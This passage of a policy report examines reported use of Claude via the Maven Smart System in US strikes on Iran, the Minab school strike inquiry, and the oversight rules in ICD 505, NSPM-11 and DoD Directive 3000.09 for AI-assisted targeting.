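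Claims about Claude are more specific and come from outside the government. Citing a March *Washington Post* report, Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS also refers to press reports that Claude was used in Iran and in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. These accounts may rest on the same few informants.

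"Generate" could describe several different tasks. Claude might have searched raw reports and proposed new targets, retrieved existing files that matched a commander's priorities, or turned detections from image software into written descriptions. "Prioritize" might mean only that it sorted a list people had already approved. Sorting an approved list leaves the evidence in each file unchanged, though it can move a doubtful target to the top. Writing a description is riskier, because the model can omit a qualifier such as "may" or treat two people with the same name as one person.

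The Pentagon has not said publicly which of these tasks Claude performed, what documents it received, or how many of its proposals staff rejected. It has not released an error rate either. CSIS also raises the possibility that the government used Anthropic's tools to write or test Maven's code, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this.

Even the gain in speed is uncertain. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo "more than doubled" that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that US forces could already strike several hundred targets a day without Maven. The two comparisons are probably based on different counts, and neither separates the effect of AI from the effects of more aircraft, more missiles or years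 of planning.

The first day's total was also unusually high. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. A drop after the first day would be expected if much of that day's list came from files that staff had prepared before the war, in which case Claude cannot have originated most of those targets. But the published figures don't separate targets in old files from new proposals.

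Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted" by July, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A command short of targets has a reason to accept weaker nominations, and software that can always propose more makes it easier to do so. There is no public evidence that Central Command accepted weaker nominations, and an outsider could not detect it from the number of strikes alone.

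### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Earlier counts were mostly higher. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported 175 or more. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group recorded the victims' names and ages, and counts more than 100 schoolchildren among the dead.

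There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the Iran school strike, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). NPR and The Intercept reported similar preliminary findings on March 11. All three outlets cited unnamed officials, some of whom could be the same people. President Trump tried to deny US responsibility, and later said that the attack was not done "on purpose" and that the investigation was continuing.

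The school stood near an active missile site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to WMAL, a Washington radio station. That makes a mistake more plausible than a deliberate attack on a school, but it does not explain how the mistake happened. The missile may have missed its intended target, or it may have hit the point given in the target file, and the file was wrong.

Most reporting suggests that the file contained an error. On July 8, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) described a CNN investigation in which three unnamed sources said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Some of the information used to identify targets in Iran was years out of date. The sources said that skipping re-verification contributed directly to the strike. Several news outlets repeated the story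 without independently confirming it.

If CNN's sources are right, someone noticed the weakness in the evidence before the attack, and the failure was mainly in not acting on it. A tool that flagged every old record might have made the warning harder to overlook, but it could also have given officers one more alert to dismiss.

### An inquiry without published findings

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after the preliminary assessment. On March 10, a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon later assigned more senior officials to the inquiry.

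Lawmakers say the official in charge submitted a first version in April. Central Command has held it since then, according to Egypt Independent, in what appears to be a reprint of CNN's report. Military officials have called the case unusually complex because of the missile site nearby. That may explain a delay in establishing who knew what, but it is a weaker reason for withholding basic facts, since a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

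In a July 13 letter, more than two dozen Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the full investigation and a public version by July 20 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

Maven was in use that day, but US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, and the software may not have played the same role in each strike. The table groups the main claims about Minab by the evidence for them.

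| Claim | Evidence made public |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Preliminary military findings, as unnamed officials described them |
| The target intelligence was out of date | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Officers ignored warnings to re-check it | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff relied too much on AI | News reports citing US officials, as O'Connor summarizes them |
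| An error by a language model led to the strike | No official finding |

O'Connor calls the strike an "AI-linked miscalculation", which goes further than the evidence in the article. The article cites former officials who say that the AI systems largely performed as programmed while the people using them struggled to keep up. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean several things. Officers may have assumed that the software had checked the age of each record, or used a ranked list in place of their own review. They may have had too little time to do anything else.

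Outdated target data can cause a disaster without any AI, for example if a clerk copies an old record into a strike list. AI could make this error more likely, since the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested often followed outdated documents even when the date was visible. It could also make the error less likely if a tool compared each old record with a recent image and detected signs of civilian use, such as a playground. To learn what role AI played at Minab, if any, investigators would need the history of the school's file, including when somebody last verified it, which programs handled it, and what the approving officer saw.

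Staffing may matter too. Congress had created a Pentagon office to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it sharply soon after taking office, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Hegseth also criticized "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began. A larger office might not have saved the school, but an inquiry limited to software would miss these decisions.

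Larry Lewis, who founded a center on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing procedures can make that kind of error faster. Lewis thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

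### The September 2026 hearing

By September 16, 2026, Minab had become part of a wider argument. At a congressional hearing that day, which Oliverio covered, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

The hearing appears to be the one listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None testified as a serving official, so the Pentagon did not have to answer them at the hearing. The commission also entered into the record Abraham's article on Lavender and a newspaper report about a drone in Ukraine guided entirely by AI. These raise different problems,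 since nobody approves a fully autonomous drone's final attack, whereas the dispute over Lavender is about how much of a check human approval provided.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses on the list, explained his reasons to O'Connor two months later. Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that operators have so little time to review a target that mistakes are certain. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. A fault in a shared system can affect every file it handles, whereas a careless analyst spoils only a few. Feldstein also thinks that the systems are mainly used to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success in the war.

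Human Rights Watch, whose deputy director for technology was another of the witnesses, had already gone further. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on armed forces basing targeting decisions on any kind of AI until new rules and safeguards are in place. It also asks governments to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. Disclosure is easier to defend on present evidence. A moratorium would prevent errors that AI introduces, but it would also let through any errors that AI now catches, and nobody outside the military can compare the two.

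Officials have made their case on other occasions, and Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision is the closest they have come to a direct reply. At a Senate hearing in the spring, Hegseth defended the wider use of AI, including in "targeting cycles", and said, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). He is concerned that a slower force would lose its advantage. That is a serious argument for using AI somewhere in targeting, but it does not establish how quickly a person can approve a strike and still notice a mistake.

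Some retired commanders support the same position with more detail. In a Task & Purpose article, Votel favours AI in target selection because it can process far more data than people can. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws the line between AI that supports a strike and AI that controls it. His distinction works well for an autonomous drone. It is less useful in the situation the witnesses had in mind, where a person formally decides but sees only what the software selected, because an officer with 20 seconds and one summary would still count as in control.

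### The comparison that nobody has published

Supporters and critics both need to know how often strikes go wrong with AI compared with similar strikes without it, but no such comparison is public for Gaza or Iran. The strike on the school in Minab shows that the US targeting process failed at least once on a day when AI was in use, but not whether the failure rate was higher or lower than in earlier wars.

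The available totals do not show how AI affected civilian deaths. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed in Iran between February 28 and April 7. Dividing that by the Pentagon's count of 13,000 strikes gives about 0.18 deaths per strike, but the result means very little. The deaths include those from Israeli attacks, while the strike count may not include Israeli strikes. The totals also do not separate strikes that involved AI from those that did not. Strikes on missile sites in open country would kill fewer civilians than strikes in cities, regardless of the software used.

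Even a good comparison of error rates would leave out the effect of volume:

> expected wrongful strikes = number of strikes × share that are wrongful

Suppose a staff without AI carries out 300 strikes and 2% of them, or 6 strikes, hit the wrong target. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but lets the staff carry out 1,000 strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises to 10. An official could then truthfully report that AI had made each strike safer, even though more civilians were in danger. Whether the extra strikes were worth it is a military and moral question that can't be answered from the error rate, because it depends on what the strikes achieved.

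A fair test would compare similar targets, with and without the software, and count the proposals that reviewers rejected as well as the strikes that went ahead. It would also need a reliable record of when staff used AI, which the Pentagon may not have. US forces acknowledged using AI to help with a series of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that, after reports of civilian deaths from the strikes in Iraq, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used in them.

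## What US intelligence policy requires

US intelligence agencies have rules that should let them determine whether AI contributed to their work, which the Pentagon could not do after its 2024 airstrikes in Iraq. The main rules are in ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The agencies' AI chief had told The Washington Times (2024) that the coming rules were meant to last no matter who was in charge.

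ODNI later made technical amendments to the policy to reflect Trump's executive orders, including one that ended federal diversity programs. The amended text still contains the oversight duties, but several of them relied on a presidential memorandum that Trump withdrew in June 2026.

### Which tools and people ICD 505 covers

ICD 505 applies to AI that intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, with some exemptions. Free public tools that an agency has not modified are exempt from everything except the risk rules. ICD 505 therefore does not require an analyst who summarizes news articles with a free chatbot to label the result, although the separate citation rules for finished intelligence may still apply. Agencies also do not have to follow the directive when they test a product before buying it.

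The last exemption covers tools that a parent department supplies, as long as they are not on intelligence networks and nobody uses them for intelligence. Under this exemption, an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon could use GenAI.mil to draft a leave policy, but not to summarize intercepts.

ICD 505 binds intelligence agencies, so it probably does not cover most targeting staff in the armed forces. It applies to an analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who summarizes four reports with a language model, but probably not to an Army targeting officer who produces the same summary with the same tool.

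### Four duties that bear on checking

Intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that derive from AI. The cockpit experiments suggest that this rule may assign responsibility for mistakes without making anyone more careful.

Staff must also be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings when appropriate. A tool that gives a conclusion without its sources would arguably fail this requirement. But ODNI sets no minimum time for review, so an analyst who is allowed to reject any summary may not have time to work out which ones should be rejected.

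Agencies must tell recipients of intelligence data, for example with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it. They can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. ODNI does not define "substantially". Presumably, writing the first draft would count and correcting an analyst's spelling would not. It is less clear whether the notice is required when a model picks the ten reports that an analyst then reads and summarizes unaided, because the model wrote none of the text but its choice of reports could have determined the conclusion.

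Agencies must keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A system that retrieves reports can do this by storing the identifiers of the passages it used. Tracing is much harder for a model trained on millions of intercepts, like the one Israel's Unit 8200 was developing. In the fictional Marev case, tracing would show that the word "may" had been dropped but, like citations, would not reveal the report that the search missed.

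A classification rule can interfere with these duties. If a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A summary of a routine report could then be marked top secret, and a colleague who knows the town in the report but lacks the clearance could not review it. Staff can apply a lower marking if existing classification guidance supports it.

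### Registries, audits, tests and waivers

Each agency in the US intelligence community must name a chief AI officer, who oversees its AI systems from adoption to removal. These officers sit on a council led by the chief AI officer for the whole community.

Agencies must enter each of their models in a central registry that staff across the community can search, although they can keep some entries in separate registries for secrecy. The registry should help when a model has a known fault or a supplier is no longer available. For instance, after the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude, a complete registry would have shown which intelligence agencies had models to replace.

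Audits must be periodic, but ODNI does not say how often. Each agency audits its own AI, and its personnel must be able to verify the results. The directive does not require an outside auditor.

Agencies must **test** for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. ODNI also leaves the sample size to them, and a small sample can miss a large increase in errors. In the earlier example, an update raises the share of summaries with a serious error from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. An agency that checked 50 summaries after the update would have a 36% chance of finding no serious errors (0.98⁵⁰). If it checked 500 before and 500 after, it would expect two or three in the first batch and ten in the second.

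An agency must give the intelligence community's AI chief at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to a system, but only if the change could seriously harm another agency's work. Replacing a model that only the agency's own analysts use would not require notice.

Agencies must tell users how to report poor performance and must have a process for dealing with inaccurate output. They also need procedures for reporting misuse to their AI chief and to oversight offices, including anonymously where appropriate. These channels could produce the record of machine errors that researchers lack, but they depend on users noticing the errors, and people seldom notice when output leaves something out.

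An agency can waive a minimum risk practice for itself without ODNI's permission, but it normally has to report the waiver within three days of issuing or renewing it. The community's AI chief then passes the waiver to ODNI's civil liberties officer. In a crisis, an agency could finish using a tool before anyone outside the agency had read the waiver.

### What someone outside an agency can verify

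The table shows what would demonstrate that an agency was meeting each duty, and who can see it under the directive.

| Duty | Evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell recipients about AI | A label on the data | Anyone who receives the data |
| Let staff reject findings | Records of output that staff changed or rejected | The agency, if it keeps them |
| Trace output to input | Stored answers and source identifiers | The agency, and readers with access to the sources |
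| Register models | Registry entries | Staff across the intelligence community, with exceptions |
| Audit and test systems | Audit and test results | The agency's own staff |
| Report waivers | Notices and inventories | The community's AI chief and ODNI's civil liberties officer |

The public sees none of this evidence, and even a minister or general who receives an assessment can check only the label. A missing label could mean that nobody used AI, that AI played a small part, that an exception applied, or that somebody forgot to add it.

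The right to reject a finding is the hardest requirement to verify. A low rejection rate could mean that the model is very accurate or that its users have stopped checking its findings. To tell which, an agency would have to plant known errors and count how many its analysts caught. ICD 505 does not require such a test.

### What June 2026 changed

In October 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, along with a risk management framework. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks. Haines required the intelligence community's own risk framework to incorporate these practices by reference, rather than copying them into ICD 505.

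On June 5, 2026, Trump signed White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products will not do.
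- **Assurance:** AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follow the law, and agencies must test and evaluate it. This pillar also limits suppliers' power over deployed systems.
- **Accountability:** agencies must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Its use must be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law.

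The text on human accountability applies only to the obligations under the fourth pillar, which concern free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting them. The pillar does not mention the accuracy of an assessment or an analyst's right to reject a machine's finding. Protections for both remain in ICD 505.

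The assurance pillar bears on accuracy, but its effect depends largely on how agencies interpret it. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Whoever writes the requirement determines whether a summary that drops the word "may" counts as a failure. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed, so an agency that never counts a model's errors would struggle to meet that definition.

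### What is left of ICD 505

Most of ICD 505 should still be in force. It rests on statutes and a much older executive order, and NSPM-11 requires agency heads to update their policies, which implies that existing policies remain in force until they are updated. The instruction to update fits poorly with reading "associated guidance" to include ICD 505 itself, though the phrase could be read that way.

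The duties to keep people responsible, let them reject findings, notify recipients, trace data, register models and run audits therefore appear to survive. The parts that relied on NSM-25, including the restrictions on use, the impact assessments and the minimum risk practices, are in doubt. The intelligence community's AI chief may have written the minimum risk practices into the community's framework, in which case agencies may still be following them. If not, the directive refers to a document that no longer has authority. The three-day waiver reports may have lapsed too, since an agency does not need a waiver from a practice that no longer applies.

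There is no sign of a public revision to the directive. FAS lists only the original version, and ODNI's archived list includes the directive without a date. Neither list is strong evidence that the directive is unrevised, because ODNI no longer updates the archived site and the FAS list omits the technical amendments. In July 2026 the intelligence community's public page, *AI Ethics*, still listed the withdrawn framework, but the page may simply not have been updated.

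Congress has written some duties into law, so a presidential memorandum cannot cancel them. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the director to maintain and annually review policies on monitoring models, retraining or retiring them, and documenting them for auditors. Amendments from December 2025 extend these policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies run on classified networks, and require testing in proportion to risk. Agency heads must also track how well their AI performs.

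The statute's non-exhaustive list of uses to test includes machine translation, object detection and object recognition, but not summarization. The statute also does not give analysts the right to reject a finding or readers the right to know that AI was involved. Those rights come from ICD 505, and a future director could remove them by rewriting it.

### The deadlines that followed

The NSPM-11 deadlines most relevant to oversight were for new rules due in 90 and 120 days, on September 3 and October 3, 2026.

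| Due | Document or program | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| September 3 | Classified annex | Not specified |
| October 3 | AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Pentagon |
| October 3 | Strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon and NSA |
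| October 3 | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Director of National Intelligence and Pentagon, through the NSA |

The governance policy is the most likely replacement for the old minimum practices. It should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for AI in other government systems. Agency heads are supposed to revise their own policies after it is issued, so a delay in issuing it would also delay a new ICD 505.

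As of early December, none of these documents appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which minimum practices, if any, apply to a language model that summarizes intercepts. The agencies may still have met their deadlines, since the annex is classified by design and White House officials review the strategy and test methods before publication.

Who writes the new policy may also affect what it says. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the governance of the Committee on National Security Systems as part of a cybersecurity policy. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A model can be secure in all three respects and still present a possibility as a fact, so the new policy will need separate rules on output quality.

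In March, before the memorandum, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed AI adoption, for cybersecurity and other tools. The visible changes since June have mostly been to the agencies' structure. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes an AI center planned at the NSA and a new CIA office for dealing with companies.

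On October 5, two days after the later deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton would also lead AI policy at the White House. The added role may help Clayton get the new rules approved, but it will leave less time to supervise how agencies apply them.

### Whether the old rules were a burden or a safeguard

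According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum, NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. NSM-25 plausibly slowed adoption, since impact assessments and tests take time, but the White House does not name a tool that it delayed. The White House also celebrates agreements that the Pentagon reached in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. NSM-25 evidently did not prevent large-scale adoption, though it may have slowed particular uses.

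Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, praised the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation for updating military AI policy and expanding technical talent. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it more neutrally as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that the White House replaced concrete steps with general promises, and that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how. The text of the memorandum supports this criticism, because it leaves most of the detail to later documents, whereas the old framework listed prohibited and high-impact uses. EPIC was writing four days after the signing, and those later documents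 could restore some of what was lost. EPIC also does not cite a case in which the old framework prevented a mistake, so it is uncertain how much practical harm losing it will do.

EPIC adds that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although US privacy and constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens. The wording could mislead an agency about whom it has to protect, but it cannot change the law, and the memorandum requires agencies to follow applicable law when carrying it out. The memorandum's civil liberties provisions do little for foreigners abroad, such as the families in Marev, who depend on the rules about reliability and on the law of war.

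Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, take positions in between. They wrote separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US research institute, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the new policy as requiring both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, a civilian standards body ran voluntary tests of advanced models. The new approach brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. Nguyen approves of the standard but warns that its value depends on the means to verify it. Internal testing suits intelligence work because testers can use real classified reports, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

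Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the nine-country experiment on automation bias, sees "more continuity than change" between the two presidents' policies. Both hold people responsible for how they use AI, a principle that experts from both parties support. Horowitz doubts whether this White House will be trusted to apply it, because accountability works only if officials respect the institutions that check them. The principle has carried over, but specific practices matter more to an analyst's daily work, and Horowitz does not discuss the loss of the old framework's minimum practices.

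Like many presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. People could still sue under other laws, but they would first have to learn that AI had affected them.

### What Congress and inspectors general can examine

The congressional intelligence committees can receive classified briefings and documents, so they can ask for the audits, waivers and test results that the public cannot see. ODNI also has directives on notifying Congress, on protecting whistleblowers, and on access for the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, Congress's audit office.

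Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* (2025), a technology vendor's summary, says that the main intelligence agencies must adopt common measures of how well they take up new technology, covering adoption, integration and operational impact. Their heads must brief Congress on the results by December 18, 2026. An agency could score well because thousands of analysts use a model every day, even if nobody knows how often its summaries are wrong, so Congress would have to ask for error rates separately.

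Inspectors general oversee the agencies from within, and their staff are cleared to read secret files. They could test the notice rule by comparing a model's usage logs with the labels on finished reports. If 300 reports drew on a model's output and only 200 of them carried a label, the inspector would have 100 to investigate. Some would involve minor uses or valid exceptions, and the rest would be violations. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill that the House intelligence committee approved for fiscal year 2027 would give the intelligence community's inspector general more powers to investigate fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, but not the quality of analysis.

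Overseers also need to check whether the records they receive are accurate. ODNI relies on agencies to report their own AI inventories and waivers, and it has had trouble with a similar arrangement for security clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in its August 2026 *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, endorsed the GAO's finding that ODNI had not given agencies adequate guidance on assessing their clearance data. ODNI had not properly reviewed the data for reliability either. If it treats AI inventories the same way, an inventory could look complete but omit the tools that most need attention.

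The Senate committee's bill would go further on AI than current law. The director would have to report on new uses of AI before agencies deploy them, and issue guidance on AI agents. The community's chief AI officer would have to review the policies for labelling AI-generated intelligence. The bill would also write ICD 203's analytic standards into law, so a director could no longer weaken them alone. The bill was still on the Senate's calendar in August.

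Two provisions of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) deal with lethal targeting. The director would have 60 days to review the rules on using AI to produce or review intelligence that informs lethal strikes, and would then have to issue policies to reduce the risks. The director would also have to require labels on AI output that helps develop or inform a lethal target. ICD 505 already requires notice when AI substantially influences intelligence data, but agencies can omit it for operational reasons, which are likely to come up often in targeting. With a label, a targeting officer would know to look more closely at a claim about a drone workshop, but would still need the original reports and enough time to read them.

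## What military doctrine and the law of war require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgement, was written for weapons, so it may not cover a language model that only summarizes reports for a target nomination. ICD 505 probably doesn't bind the military staff who use the model. The law of war and the general rules on targeting apply to every strike, whatever software the staff used, but they don't specify how a commander should check a machine's summary.

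### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers software that advises

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets.

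Two passages in the directive support opposite answers about whether it covers advisory software. The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to exclude a program that reads reports and writes summaries. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank those already selected. The Maven Smart System helps with all three tasks.

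The answer therefore depends on whether Maven is part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. Maven arguably qualifies when a user picks a target and orders the strike through the same platform. The case for excluding its LLM tools seems stronger. Maven serves many weapons that can all operate without it, and an assistant that summarizes intercepts is even further removed from those weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a ruling on the question.

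Even if the directive covered such a tool, the tool would not need the review by three senior officials that many autonomous weapons must pass. Other requirements would apply, and some would help an officer check a summary.

| Requirement for covered systems | What it could mean for a summarizing tool |
|---|---|
| Data sources that relevant staff can understand and audit | An officer can open the reports behind each sentence |
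| Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Testers plant false reports and manipulative text |
| Further tests after changes | Testers examine a replacement for Claude before staff rely on it |
| Operators trained in the system's limits | Officers learn that summaries tend to drop qualifiers and omit facts |
| A legal review | Lawyers examine the tool before the Pentagon buys or modifies it |

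The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020 and reproduced in the directive, also apply to AI outside weapons. One requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Maven's open-ended LLM tools fit this requirement poorly. But the principles do not name an official who must approve a tool, and few people are available to enforce them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

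A Pentagon official described the directive more simply in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain that phrase, and it permits autonomous weapons, usually after senior officials have approved them.

### The update that President Trump ordered

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to the timeline in Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That instruction is about who may give orders and does not mention software that advises.

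The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. One may exist internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changes the wording on human judgement or covers decision-support systems. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with related plans, including a new command for drones and robots that is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

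Senator Ruben Gallego worried about a rushed revision, and in a June letter (Gallego, 2026) he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to set out in law the human role in decisions to use force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

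The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed standard in June in its annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. Investigators would want such records after a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

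NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not spell out what that judgement involves. An officer with a stop button and a complete log could still approve everything on the screen. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

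A law would be harder to set aside than a directive. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. The directive's testing rules are not statutory, so the board may be able to waive them.

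### What targeting doctrine demands whatever the tool

US doctrine requires staff to identify a target, check it against the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, get legal advice and obtain approval from a commander with the authority to give it. These duties still apply when a language model prepares the file.

Positive identification means "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The doctrine does not express this as a percentage. In the fictional Marev example, counting one informant three times raised the estimated probability of a drone workshop from 43% to 87%. On any ordinary reading, 43% is not reasonable certainty, but some officers might accept 87%. A summary that doesn't show that several reports came from the same source can therefore make a target appear to meet the standard when it does not.

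A model's errors can also undermine the no-strike list. A protected building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. If a model changes "soldiers may have visited the school" to "soldiers use the school", it gives staff a false reason to override the school's entry on the list. Staff should check the original report before they accept that a protected site has become a target.

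Staff using the Joint Chiefs' method for estimating civilian harm first determine whether they can positively identify the object they want to attack, and the rest of the calculation depends on that answer. The method does not account for civilians passing through the area whom staff do not know about, so a precise estimate is not evidence that a building is empty.

Legal advice and command approval depend on people with enough time and independence to object. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He also cut the civilian-harm office. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected, but that office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Fewer people may therefore be available to carry out the written duties, which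 remain in place.

*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) brought wider attention to a 230-page Joint Chiefs manual on preparing targets. The manual warns in bold type that carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions". It predates the use of language models in targeting, but "due diligence" today would presumably include asking which statements in a target file came from a language model.

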